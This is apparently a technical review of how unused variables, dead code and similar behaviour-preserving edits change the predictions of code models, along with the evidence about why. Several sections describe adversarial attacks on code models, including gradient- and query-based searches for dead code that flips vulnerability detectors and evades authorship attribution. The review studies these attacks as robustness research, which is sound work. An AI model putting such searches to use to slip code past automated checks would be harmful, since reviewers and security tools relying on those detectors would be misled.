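The weakest check is whether the edited program still parses. *HEJ-Robust* applies its structural edits only where the result is syntactically valid, which catches a missing bracket but would pass the broken ticket function. Compiling the program catches more errors, including the split constant and the missing loop variable, but also misses the ticket function.

Detecting a change in behaviour requires running the code. Spiess and colleagues ran each edited program on its original input and compared the outputs, which they describe as a "sanity-check". Quiring and colleagues ran their edited contest programs on the test file that came with each problem, and every output matched. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee equivalence. For example, some of the library functions they swapped behave differently when memory runs out, and one of their edits replaces a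 string of any length with an array of fixed size.

The most thorough check is the *differential testing* by Mahmud and colleagues, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what happens. They used three large Python projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics), sqlfluff (checking database queries) and xarray (labelled tables of numbers). They applied each of their 14 edits alone, at every suitable place in a project, so that any difference could be traced to one edit. They then ran all of the project's tests, which numbered 12,994, 10,060 and 19,917 respectively. No test changed its outcome under any of the edits.

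They ran a second check on every edited project they gave to a coding agent. The tests that expose the reported fault still had to fail, and the tests that already passed still had to pass. They left the test files unedited, so the standard for a successful repair stayed the same.

This is strong evidence, but Mahmud and colleagues rightly call it "evidence rather than proof". A test can reveal a difference only if it runs the affected code on an input that triggers the difference and checks the part of the result that changed. A test that calls `next_ticket` once runs the affected code but still misses the error. Developers chose the 43,000 passing tests, often to exercise the same few functions in slightly different ways, so the tests can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate as a random sample could.

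For the simplest edits, though, we can prove that behaviour stays the same. Suppose we add `int spare = 42;` to a Java method that contains no other `spare`. Storing a fixed number can't raise an exception or depend on anything else, no later line reads the variable, and a running Java program has no ordinary way to list its own local variables. Every other statement therefore does what it did before. This argument fails for `int spare = next();`, and it fails in Python for a function that calls `locals()`. Hort and his co-authors want researchers to build a shared collection of edits that come with proofs, and dead stores of this kind would be an easy place to start. Proofs of single edits would also cover combinations of them, since a series of edits preserves behaviour if each one does.

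### Tasks where behaviour settles the answer

Even a proven edit meets only the first condition. Metamorphic testing has always included the second. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* explains that a broken relation reveals a fault only if every correct system would satisfy that relation. In the survey's example, a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative should give the same label when "good" becomes "excellent", but a program that awards stars could reasonably give an extra one. Whether the relation holds depends on what the tester asks for, and the same is true of questions about code.

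Output prediction meets the second condition almost by definition, because the correct answer is the program's behaviour on one input. The wording of the question still matters a little. Spiess and colleagues also test inputs that crash the program, and they record the exception's type and message, such as "list index out of range". If they had asked for the full error report, which includes a line number, an inserted line could have changed the correct answer.

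In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, the model is given a program before and after a refactoring and must detect whether the change introduced a fault. The researchers added unused fields and dead variables to only the "before" version in all 226 cases. These additions don't affect the return values, printed output or exceptions that the tests check, so they should not change whether the refactoring is correct.

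In clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code are copies of each other, inserting dead code leaves the correct answer unchanged only for some types of clone. Researchers define three types by similar text and a fourth by shared function, where the code may look quite different. A dead store turns an exact copy into a near copy, so a detector of exact copies should change its answer, but a detector of the fourth type should not. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tests detectors of this fourth type and finds a substantial gap between their benchmark scores and their robustness to rewriting. It also finds that different ways of writing the same kind of edit can expose different errors, even when the number and location of the edits are the same, so a claim of robustness to dead code means little unless the study describes the dead code it used.

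An edit leaves the correct answer to a repair task unchanged if success means passing the tests. The patch for the edited program may have to look different, but it has to pass the same tests. The edit can still make the task harder. Mahmud and colleagues, for instance, plant dead methods named after words in the fault report, which would slow down a person searching the project too.

In defect detection, whether dead code changes the correct answer depends on what the label means. Devign's labels concern vulnerability, so the answer should stay the same, because whether an attacker can exploit a function depends on what the function does. But whether a function contains a mistake depends on what the programmer meant it to do, and dead code is evidence about that. *Unreachable Code*, a documentation page for the security company Xygeni's code checker, explains that unreachable code typically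 points to a logic error or to leftovers from a restructuring. If a function computes a discount and never uses it, the programmer most likely forgot to subtract it. When the question is as vague as "is this code buggy?", it is therefore reasonable for a model to rate the function as more suspicious after an experimenter adds such a line.

### Tasks where the text carries part of the answer

People choose method names for reasons that don't show up in behaviour. Two methods that both add up an array might be called `sum` and `totalPrice`, and neither name is wrong. Code that has no effect on the result can still help to choose between them. For example, the leftover line `double taxRate = 0.2;` would make `totalPrice` a better guess.

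This makes insertion and removal unequal as tests of naming. The method's author wrote the original code, so removing part of it may destroy a real clue to the name. A line that an experimenter inserts at random carries no information about the author's purpose, so the best name stays the same. But the model's input doesn't show who wrote the line, and if the line mentions tax, a careful human reader would be misled too. A neutral insertion is a fairer test, and it's hard to defend a model that renames `sum` to `getCount` because of an unused, meaningless string.

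A program can have more than one accurate summary, and one summary can fit two programs that behave differently. After the dead store is added, "adds up the array" is still accurate, and so is "adds up the array and declares an unused variable". *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) changes a program's behaviour and checks whether the model's summary changes with it. In one case, neither summary mentioned the return value that the edit had altered, so both were accurate. In another, the edited condition checked whether a list's length was less than one, but the model still wrote "greater than 1", which is wrong. Comparing the wording of summaries would treat these two cases alike, so someone has to judge whether each summary is true of its own program.

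Code completion breaks the condition more thoroughly. Suppose a programmer has just typed `int spare = 42;` and asks the model for the next line. People usually declare a variable because they are about to use it, so a suggestion that uses `spare` is a good one. The line isn't dead yet, because the code that might read `spare` hasn't been written. Asgari and colleagues make the related point that in translation, optimisation and program synthesis, a different output may be acceptable or even the aim. A translator can keep a dead store or leave it out, so it is better to compare the two translations by running them than by reading them.

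### Tasks where the model should react

Inserting dead code changes the correct answer in code review and dead-code detection. A reviewer should comment on an added `if (false) { total = -1; }`, which Xygeni's checker would report, and a dead-code detector should flag it. A metamorphic test for these tasks must therefore check that the answer changes after the edit and changes back once the line is removed.

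Behaviour doesn't help with authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a program. Quiring and colleagues used 1,632 files by 204 competitors in Google's Code Jam contest, all of whom had solved the same eight problems. The 204 solutions to each problem do the same job, so a system that used only behaviour could do no better than guess at random, and would be right about 0.5% of the time. The two attribution systems in the study reached 90.4% and 88.4% accuracy, so nearly all of their success came from style.

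Part of that style is where a programmer declares variables, such as whether a loop variable is declared inside the loop or above it. Moving a single declaration changes how often certain words appear and which parts of the syntax tree sit next to each other. Both attribution systems use such features, though one uses only the words. Quiring and colleagues built an attack that searches for short sequences of edits that change the systems' predictions. It chooses from 36 edits, which include moving loop-variable declarations, deleting functions that nothing calls and deleting global variables that nothing uses. Accuracy fell to about 1%, usually after changes to fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74 lines.

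The attack could also make one programmer's code pass for another's. Given two samples of the imitated programmer's code, it succeeded in 77% of attempts against one system and 81% against the other. Declaration edits made up 14% and 18% of the changes it used. Quiring and colleagues left out junk code so that the result would look plausible. Fifteen people who tried to spot the altered files were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

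This is a serious weakness for anyone who would use authorship attribution as evidence in court. The real author is the same after the edits, so the new verdicts are wrong. But they don't show whether the systems understood the programs, because understanding what a program does wouldn't identify its author. A system that ignored declaration style would be harder to fool, but it would lose some of the information it needs to identify authors.

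Inferring poor understanding from changed answers is therefore safest for output prediction, and reasonable for refactoring checks, the fourth type of clone and repairs judged by tests, as long as the researchers have checked their edits by running the code. For naming and summaries, they must also show that no sensible reader would have changed the answer. The inference doesn't work for completion, code review or attribution. This limits what the older evidence can show, because Rabin and his co-authors tested their millions of edited Java methods only on naming. The unused strings they inserted were neutral enough that most of the changed names probably were mistakes or signs of instability, but testing output prediction would have left far less room for argument.

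## How often random edits and searched edits change predictions

Suppose that 3% of trivial edits change a model's answer about a program. A developer who makes one *random edit*, chosen without looking at the model's response, has a 3% chance of changing the answer. Someone who wants to change the answer can try 50 edits on the same model and keep one that works, a *searched edit*. If the edits act independently, this search succeeds on about 78% of programs (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

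The 78% figure depends heavily on the assumption that edits succeed or fail independently. If 3% of programs have predictions that every edit changes, and the other 97% have predictions that no edit changes, the average is still 3%, but the search succeeds on only 3% of programs, however many edits it tries. If each program has one or two edits among its 50 that change the prediction, the average is again about 3%, but the search always succeeds. A 3% rate for random edits is therefore compatible with almost any search success rate, and failures may be rare in ordinary use even when a search usually succeeds.

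A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful edit exists, so worst-case accuracy measured by search is an upper limit on the true value. Random tests can miss rare failures. If 1,000 random edits change no predictions, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

### Random edits on the early networks

Rabin and colleagues compared the unused string with five other random edits. They trained code2vec, code2seq and a GGNN on each of three Java collections and had the nine resulting models name methods from new projects. For each place in a method where an edit could go, they made a copy with only that change, but they inserted the unused string only once per method. This produced about 2.8 million edited copies in total.

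The table shows the prediction change rate for each edit, averaged over the three collections and weighted by the number of edited copies.

| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an unused string | 33.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| Rename a variable | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |
| Swap true and false for one variable, and adjust its uses | 49.2% | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
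| Turn a `switch` into `if` statements | 38.4% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4% | 43.3% | 29.0% |

Inserting the unused string was the least disruptive edit for code2vec and the second least disruptive for code2seq, but the second most disruptive for the GGNN. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the first two models can give the new paths little weight. A GGNN passes signals for only a limited number of steps, so irrelevant nodes may crowd out useful ones.

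The rows aren't quite comparable because the edits went into different methods. An unused string can be added even to a two-line method, but the loop edit requires a method with a loop, and a method with ten variables appears ten times in the renaming test. Long methods therefore count for more in the other rows than in the unused-string row, and code2vec and code2seq change their answers more often on long methods. The models' original accuracy also affects the results, because wrong answers change more easily than correct ones. On the largest collection, code2vec's original answer was correct for 28% of the copies in the unused-string test and 19% in the renaming test.

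A fairer comparison counts only the answers that were correct before the edit. On the largest collection, inserting the unused string made 13% of code2vec's correct answers wrong, and renaming a variable made 17% wrong. The figures were 18% and 24% for code2seq, and about 5% for both edits for the GGNN. For all three models, inserting the string spoiled at least three quarters as many correct answers as renaming a variable.

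### Random edits on transformers

Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in transformers in *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*. They wrote 27 transformations for Java and 24 for Python, in five groups: changes to whole blocks, insertions and deletions, changes to single statements, changes to single tokens, and renaming. They trained six-layer transformers on about 165,000 Java functions and 252,000 Python functions from public projects for three tasks: predicting the next token, finding the function that matches a description, and writing a summary. They tested each edit only on functions it could change and averaged the results of three runs.

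They report how far scores fell but not how often predictions changed. For completion and search, the score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right answer comes first in the model's list, ½ if it comes second, and so on. For summaries, it is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the summary shares with a human-written one. The percentages are relative to the original score, so the 26.8% fall in the table's Java search column is a drop from 0.325 to 0.238.

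| Group of edits | Completion (Java / Python) | Search (Java / Python) | Summaries (Java / Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | −10.6% / −12.5% | −26.8% / −23.3% | −5.3% / −5.2% |
| Changes to single statements | −1.7% / −1.7% | +0.3% / −0.9% | −0.4% / −0.4% |
| Renaming | −9.5% / −8.7% | −42.2% / −38.2% | −8.0% / −4.8% |

The first row covers seven edits, not only dead code: adding unrelated comments, junk code, a final return statement or unrelated imports, and deleting comments, print statements or unused variables. Only junk code has separate results. Inserting it in the middle of a function lowered the search score by 25.3% in Java and 14.8% in Python, and the summary score by 12.1% and 11.4%.

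The effect of junk code on code search depended heavily on its position. At the end of the function, it lowered scores by 16.0% in Java and 10.6% in Python. At the front, it lowered them by 42.7% in Java and 88.2% in Python, from 0.390 to 0.046 in the Python case. A second transformer, which also received the syntax tree, dropped by 86% in the same Python test but only 15% in Java. The steepest drops occurred in one language, on one task and at one position, so they probably reflect how these models process the start of a Python function more than the effect of dead code in general. The drop in summary scores varied much less with position, from 11.3% to 12.5% in Java.

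Search is the best of the three tasks for testing robustness, because a function that matched a description before the edit still matches it afterwards. The completion figures are harder to interpret, because the edit may change the best next token.

### Choosing the name of an unused variable

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) took Java methods that code2vec had named correctly and searched for one small edit that would make the prediction wrong. In the dead-code version of the attack, they added an unused variable at the end of the method and used the search to choose its name. For example, code2vec predicted the name `sort` for a sorting method with 98.5% confidence. After they added `int upperhexdigits;`, it predicted `escape` with 100% confidence.

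The search uses *gradients*, which developers normally calculate when training a neural network to see how a small change to each internal weight would alter the error. Yefet and his co-authors kept the weights fixed and calculated the gradient for the variable's name instead. This ranks the names in the model's vocabulary by how strongly each should shift the prediction away from the correct answer. The search tries the top names on the model and, if none of them works, repeats the calculation from there. It needs access to the model's internals or to a close imitation of the model.

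The search changed 78% of the correct answers by choosing the name of one unused variable. (The match with the invented example above is a coincidence.) Renaming an existing variable changed 94%. The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to 94% for causing any error and 89% for causing a chosen one, both from renaming. The paper also tests attacks on two graph networks, but only by renaming.

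Yefet and colleagues also ran a version that tried a few random names, as many as the search was allowed. When the edit inserted an unused variable, this version changed 45% of the correct predictions, more than half the search's success rate.

That 45% fits reasonably well with the random test by Rabin and colleagues, in which inserting a single unused string changed 13% of code2vec's correct predictions on the same Java collection. The attack can try at most six names per method, and six independent tries at 13% would change 58%. The measured 45% is somewhat lower, as we would expect if some methods are easier to disturb than others. The agreement can only be rough because the two groups used differently trained copies of code2vec and different kinds of variable.

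Forcing a model to make a particular wrong prediction is much harder than forcing just any wrong prediction. Yefet and his co-authors picked ten common method names at random as targets. When their search inserted an unused variable, the model predicted the target name in 2% to 22% of attempts for nine of the targets, and in 77% for the tenth, `mergeFrom`. They found that adding the line `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` for several unrelated methods, but they report that such reusable edits are rare. A variable name that causes a wrong prediction in one method usually doesn't do so in others, which is one reason a programmer is unlikely to choose such a name by accident.

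Yefet and his co-authors say they were testing their attack and the defences against it, not measuring how robust the models are. Quoting the 78% as a failure rate therefore uses it for a purpose they did not intend.

### Several edits at once

A real change to a program often involves more than one edit. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) tested sequences of edits on the naming task. Their search first lists possible sequences, leaving blanks for the names and strings, and then fills the blanks either at random or with a gradient method adapted from Yefet's. One of their eight types of edit adds the unreachable branch `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }` at the start or end of the method. Another adds a print statement, so not all eight strictly preserve behaviour.

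The first experiment tested each type of edit separately on a small Java dataset. The sequence model, which reads a method as a string of word pieces, had an F1 score of 37.8 on the original methods. Inserting an unreachable branch with a random variable name lowered the score by 4.0 points, and using a name chosen by gradient lowered it by 7.7. Code2seq scored 41.4 on the original methods and lost 1.4 points with the random name and 2.9 with the gradient-chosen one. Choosing the name by gradient therefore roughly doubled the drop in both models.

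Dead code did more harm here than renaming one local variable, which lowered the sequence model's score by 0.3 points with a random name and 2.2 with a chosen one. In Yefet's results for code2vec, renaming did more harm, so neither edit is consistently more harmful than the other.

Selection also increases the effect of the attack that Ramakrishnan and colleagues call random. When all eight types of edit are available, the attack fills the blanks at random but keeps whichever result most degrades the model's prediction for each method, which makes it a searched edit by the definition used here. Keeping the worst of the eight lowered the sequence model's score by 8.3 points, while no single type with a random filling lowered it by more than 4.0.

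The next table shows how the F1 scores fell as the number of edits grew.

| Attack | Sequence model | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| One edit, random blanks | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| One edit, blanks chosen by gradient | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Five edits, random blanks | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Five edits, blanks chosen by gradient | 11.5 | 15.5 |

Five edits reduced performance by far less than five times as much as one edit. With blanks chosen by gradient, the sequence model lost 14.5 points to one edit and 26.3 to five. The other three collections in the study, one in Java and two in Python, show the same pattern. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of five edits, because the search tried every type of single edit but only ten of the 32,768 possible sequences of five. In a check on another model, trying fifty sequences instead of ten lowered performance by a further 2.3 points.

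Rabin and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off with renaming. When they renamed a quarter, half and three quarters of the variables in a method, 46%, 53% and 57% of code2vec's predictions changed on the largest collection. Neither study shows the effect of adding more and more dead code alone, because the sequences of five mix all eight types and Rabin and colleagues never inserted more than one string.

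### Searching with only the model's answers

An attacker can't get gradients from a model that is available only through a company's interface. *DIP* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023) presents a search that needs only answers from the target model. It adds one unused string variable whose text is a line of code copied from an unrelated program. The search uses a separate public model to find candidate lines and places to insert them, then tries these options until the target's answer changes or the options run out.

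A search for dead code that changes a model's prediction succeeded on 43.9% of programs on average across nine models, with rates ranging from 31.1% to 61.4%. The models were three transformers, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each tuned separately for clone detection, defect detection and authorship attribution. A successful attack took about 106 queries to the target model. The search outperformed two earlier attacks that rename variables, which averaged 34.1% and 25.1% and needed four to five times as many queries.

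By the paper's formula, these success rates are shares of all test programs, including those the model had already got wrong. That makes a big difference in defect detection, where GraphCodeBERT classified only 64% of functions correctly. The search's 49.7% success rate there means that it changed roughly 77% of the correct predictions. But a model with 64% accuracy on a yes-or-no question probably makes many predictions with low confidence, and small edits can change those.

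Na and colleagues tested their guided search against CodeBERT's clone detector, then replaced one guided choice at a time with a random one. The full search succeeded on 46.7% of programs and needed 20 queries per success. Picking the line to copy from each source program at random gave 47.0% and 110 queries, choosing random positions gave 46.7% and 30, and randomly ordering the source programs gave 45.2% and 26. Na and colleagues conclude that every part makes the attack more effective, but their figures show that the guidance mostly reduces the number of queries and barely changes the success rate.

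These figures also show that programs differ widely in how easily an edit changes the model's prediction. The search could try 30 different lines at each position, or 300 tries for a function with ten positions. If every try had a 1-in-20 chance of changing the prediction on every program, almost no program would keep its prediction through 300 tries, but more than half kept theirs through the whole search. Trying the most promising options first explains some of the early successes. Still, the prediction seems to change almost at once for some programs in the search and not at all for others, so the independence assumption behind the 78% example clearly fails here.

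In a side experiment closer to an ordinary edit, they added the same string to every program, with a single try for each. The string contained a few English sentences, including "Hello, World!" and some praise for Python. It succeeded on 0.1% of programs, compared with 46.7% for the search on the same model. The content of an insertion clearly matters, and English text may be unusually harmless. Even so, the 46.7% alone is a poor guide to what one unused string normally does to this model.

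Edits found by searching against one model sometimes change the predictions of other models too. When Na and colleagues reused their successful edits on a different clone detector, between 13% and 31% worked again. Although the search did not target the second detector, these edits are hardly typical, because they were selected for succeeding against the first.

### Searches in 2026

Newer searches use language models to write the edits. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, describe Strike, a system in which a language model writes one to four lines of dead code to suit each part of the program. If dead code alone doesn't change the target model's answer, Strike rewrites loops and conditions, then reorders statements and finally renames identifiers. An attack counts as a success only if the target model did well enough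 on the task before the edits.

Across three small transformers, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT, Strike succeeded on an average of 35.5% of programs in clone detection, 73.5% in summarisation and 98.5% in vulnerability detection. The summarisation figure may overstate the damage, because an attack counts as successful when the summary's BLEU score against the reference falls to zero, and an accurate summary in different words could also score zero.

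Duan and colleagues don't report how well dead code works alone, but they did run Strike without it. The average success rate over the three tasks fell from 77% to 67% for CodeBERT, from 66% to 61% for CodeGPT and from 65% to 58% for CodeT5. Removing renaming instead lowered the rate to between 29% and 38%. Dead code therefore improves a search that has other options, but renaming improves it far more.

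Strike had a 98.9% success rate against CodeBERT's vulnerability detector, but it made 1,505 queries per function on average. Because it stops as soon as the answer changes, only about one in 1,500 queries produced a changed answer, even though the search was designed to find one. For CodeBERT's summaries, it was about one in 170. These aren't failure rates for ordinary edits, because the search chose which versions to test, but they show how a search can fool a model on nearly every program even when nearly all the edits it tries leave the answer unchanged.

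Duan and colleagues also checked whether their edits preserved behaviour. For vulnerability detection, they report compiling and running about 88% of the eligible functions before and after the edits. More than 98% of those kept the same outcome, and excluding the rest lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point.

It is unclear which functions that execution check used. The paper says they come from Juliet, a suite of test programs that can be compiled and run. But it lists 27,318 functions, exactly as many as in Devign, and its test set is also the same size as Devign's. The models' accuracy of about 64% is close to what Na and his co-authors' models reached on Devign. Devign consists of isolated functions, which nobody could run in this way. Until someone explains the match, the execution check deserves less trust than its figures would otherwise warrant.

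The newest model on which Strike had a clear result was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the model was tuned for vulnerability detection, Strike changed its predictions in 99.96% of cases, with an average of 806 queries. That model and the three main targets are far smaller than the systems programmers use in 2026, so none of these success rates should be assumed to apply to those systems.

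Some tests of models that write code also reuse parts of the older searches. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), which audits methods meant to make such models produce safer programs, uses DIP's placement strategy to decide where to insert dead code.

### Removal and declaration edits

None of these studies gives a separate figure for removing an unused variable or for separating a declaration from its first assignment. Only Li and colleagues tested both, and they averaged the results with those of other edits.

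Removing unused variables is one of the seven edits in the insertion and deletion group. That group lowered the Java search score by 26.8%, but junk code alone lowered it by 25.3%, so the group figure doesn't show whether removing unused variables is harmless or just as disruptive as junk code.

There is slightly more evidence on declaration edits. Li and colleagues' group of ten changes to single statements includes three declaration edits, which they applied only to Java. One splits `int i=0` into a declaration and an assignment, and the other two move the declaration of a loop variable into or out of the loop. The whole group had almost no effect on the Java scores, which fell by 1.7% in completion and 0.4% in summaries and rose by 0.3% in search.

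This suggests that declaration edits do little harm to these transformers, but a single edit could do much more harm than the average. If nine of the ten edits had no effect and all ten counted equally, the tenth could lower the completion score by 17% and the average drop would still be 1.7%. A model's score can also stay steady while many of its answers change, as happened with the GGNN. The closest thing to a searched test of removal and declaration edits is the authorship attack by Quiring and his co-authors, which mixed these edits with many other changes.

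For these edits, the random and searched results should be closer together, because there are far fewer edited versions to search. A method with one unused variable allows only one removal, and a method with four declarations that can be split has only 15 edited versions. A tester can run the model on all of them to find the exact worst case for that set of edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested a similar edit, unrolling a `while` loop by one step, which leaves no blank to fill. The drop in each model's score was the same with and without the gradient: 0.0 points for the sequence model and 0.4 for code2seq.

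Trying every removal and every split on a set of ordinary methods would therefore take little compute, and it would help test whether models fail because the edited code looks unfamiliar.

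## What in an edit moves the prediction

Inserting the line `int spare = 42;` adds a new word to a program, makes the method longer, moves every later line down and makes the code look slightly odd. Any of these changes could alter a model's prediction, and most studies of dead code vary all of them together.

### The words inside the dead code

Experiments that change only the name in an edit, and keep its form, give the clearest evidence about the effect of words. In the attacks by Yefet, Ramakrishnan and their colleagues, names chosen by gradient did roughly twice as much damage as random ones, so the choice of word strongly affects these models' predictions, even in code that has no effect when run.

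The random names still did considerable damage, so there may be other causes. But a random name taken from real code may suggest a wrong answer by accident, as `closeWindow` might in a method that adds up an array. A better comparison would put `closeWindow`, `spare` and a nonsense name such as `qzxv` in the same place in the same method, but none of these studies did that. Na and colleagues came closest with their English sentences, but they tried only one such insertion per program, compared with many in their search.

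### Dilution

Irrelevant code might also do harm just by being there, because it competes with useful code for the model's attention. A transformer updates its representation of each token by taking a weighted average over the tokens in its input. It gives every token a score and then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Li and colleagues give the standard rule, which in simplified notation is:

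```
weight of item j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all items)
```

Here is an invented example. An input has 50 items, of which one informative item scores 3 and the other 49 score 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the informative item gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 49), or 0.29 of the weight. Adding more items lowers that share:

| Items added | Weight of the informative item |
|---|---|
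| None | 0.29 |
| 5 items scoring 0 (about one dead store) | 0.27 |
| 50 items scoring 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 item scoring 3 | 0.23 |

With these numbers, one neutral line has little effect. An added item that looks as relevant as the real one gets as much weight as 20 irrelevant items, so one misleading word could do more harm than several lines of neutral code.

The informative item's weight must fall if the existing scores stay the same, but the drop may be small. A real model may have learned to give dead code very low scores, or to score useful items much higher than the rest. If the informative item scored 6 instead of 3, the 50 extra items would lower its weight only from 0.89 to 0.80. Real transformers also repeat this averaging over many layers, and a lower weight changes the answer only if another answer was nearly as likely.

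code2vec is closer to the example because it takes a single weighted average, over paths between the leaves of the syntax tree. A short line can add many paths. Ten leaves form 45 pairs, and three more leaves bring the total to 78. Dilution should therefore affect short methods most, but in the 2020 tests by Rabin, Bui and their co-authors, code2vec changed its answers more often on long methods. That is some evidence against dilution as the main cause, though not much, because long methods may be harder to name in the first place and uncertain answers change easily.

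### Length and position

Many older models accept only a fixed number of tokens. CodeBERT's limit is 512, so a function of 505 tokens fits. If someone adds 20 tokens of dead code at the top and the software cuts off the excess, the last 13 tokens of real code are lost, perhaps including the return statement. A mistake is then hardly evidence that the model misunderstood the dead code, because it received an incomplete program. Adding the same 20 tokens at the end would remove no real code. Deleting an unused variable from an overlong function could improve the prediction by bringing a useful line back within the limit.

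Li and colleagues found that in code search, junk code did far more harm at the front of a function than at the end. Truncation could explain part of this finding, but not why junk code at the end still lowered the Java score by 16%.

An insertion also changes the position of every token after it. The original transformer design gives each token a code for its absolute position, such as 40th or 41st, so a new line at the top changes the code of every token below it. A later design, *relative position encoding*, uses the distance between two tokens instead. Inserting a line increases that distance only for pairs on opposite sides of the line.

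Li and colleagues tested both designs on the same edits. Relative encoding made transformers that read code as a plain sequence more robust to most of the edits, but it did little for those that also received the syntax tree. Because the words and added length were the same for both designs, shifted positions probably account for some of the damage to the plain-sequence models.

### Dead code and half-written functions

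Dead code caused some of its largest drops in performance in code completion. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave models a description of a Python function and the first half of a correct solution. The models had to write the rest, and tests checked the result. The problems came from two public benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

Wang and colleagues' dead-code edit inserts a loop that runs zero times, or an `if` whose condition is always false, at a random place in the half-written solution and fills the block with a copy of a nearby statement. They made five random versions of each problem and counted it as solved only if the model passed on all five, which gives worst-case accuracy over those versions. They tested nine models with 1 to 16 billion parameters from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families. The table shows the results for the strongest, a 16-billion-parameter CodeGen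 model specialised in Python.

| Edit to the half-written solution | Versions | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| Insert dead code | 5 | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Rename a variable to a random string | 5 | 47.0% | 42.6% |
| Insert blank lines at random places | 5 | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Insert one blank line at the end | 1 | 53.7% | 52.5% |

Dead code lowered this model's score by 71% on HumanEval and 90% on MBPP, relative to the original score. Across all nine models, scores fell by 68% to 77% on HumanEval and 90% to 95% on MBPP. The Python CodeGen models with 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters each lost about 71% on HumanEval, so larger models were no more robust in relative terms. Random blank lines also move the code down but lowered scores far less, so shifted lines can explain only a small part of the effect.

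One insertion does less damage than these figures suggest, because a problem counts as failed if the model fails on any of its five versions. With a 71% fall, the average failure rate per insertion could be anywhere from 14%, if each affected problem failed on just one version, to 71%, if each failed on all five. In a smaller experiment with only one version of each edit, dead code and five milder code edits together still lowered the HumanEval score by 55%, which suggests that the rate is not near the bottom of that range.

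Wang and colleagues report that dead code is especially misleading when the model has to continue right after it. In their example, a function converts a number to another base, and the edited prompt ends like this:

```python
    ret = ""
    while x > 0:
        for _i_3 in range(0):
            return ret
```

The inner loop never runs. The 16-billion-parameter model completed the original correctly, but here it added only an empty line, perhaps because `return ret` made the function look finished. *CodeFort* (2024), a paper on training models to withstand such edits, gives a similar example in which a 6-billion-parameter model fails when a redundant `if` block comes just before the point of completion.

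These are chosen examples, and Wang and colleagues don't compare failure rates for insertions near the end with those for insertions further up. Insertions near the end could plausibly matter more, because a model that writes code token by token depends heavily on the latest lines. But the example changes more than position. The dead loop contains a copy of the function's real last line, and because Python marks blocks by indentation, the model has to reduce the indentation to leave the loop. In Java, a brace would close the dead block before the model started generating.

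The edit itself may also be faulty. Another of Wang and colleagues' illustrations inserts `if False: break` above a function's first loop. In current versions of Python, a `break` outside a loop is a syntax error even in a branch that never runs, so no completion of that prompt could pass. Some older versions accepted it. Wang and colleagues don't say how often their edit produced such code, but an edit that copies nearby statements can easily do so.

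Two later projects build on *ReCode*. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extends it to Java, C++ and JavaScript, which makes it possible to check whether Python's indentation is part of the problem. It also adds stricter tests. In one example, a Java function that should return the distinct elements of a list in order passes the original tests but fails on a list of negative numbers. Weak tests can therefore hide errors both before and after an edit.

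*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) adds results for the newer models Llama 3 and Code Llama. It finds that changes to whole sentences or statements generally do less harm than changes to single words, which seems to conflict with the *ReCode* result. But this ranking is weak evidence about dead code, because the study pools edits to code, comments and task descriptions, and only 38% of its inputs contain partial code. The paper also finds that Llama 3, a general model, is sometimes more robust than Code Llama, which specialises in code.

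### Predictions that rest on a few tokens

When a prediction depends on only a few words, one wrong word can easily change it. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) shrank programs while keeping the prediction the same, to find out how much of a program a model needs. Their tool cuts a program into pieces, deletes one piece at a time and keeps any deletion that leaves the prediction unchanged. It then tries smaller pieces and stops when deleting any single token would change the prediction or make the input invalid.

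One test method sets up a screen in an Android app and calls `super.onCreate`. code2vec correctly named it `onCreate`, and still did so with 79% confidence when the whole method had shrunk to this:

```
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

Everything specific to Android is gone. A programmer would also treat the call as a strong clue, so code2vec's use of it is reasonable, but the prediction evidently didn't require the rest of the method.

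On average, the tool removed 62% of the tokens it was allowed to remove for code2vec and 61% for code2seq. In a second task, finding a variable that a programmer used by mistake in place of another, it removed 94% for a recurrent network and 89% for a transformer. The tool had to keep every occurrence of a variable in that task, so the predictions depended on little besides the variables themselves.

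If a prediction depends on one or two words, neutral dead code should usually not change it, but dead code that contains a strong clue to another answer could. This is consistent with the difference in effect between random and gradient-chosen names. The programs shrank by 65% when the prediction was wrong and by 63% when it was right, so the wrong answers also depended on small parts of the input.

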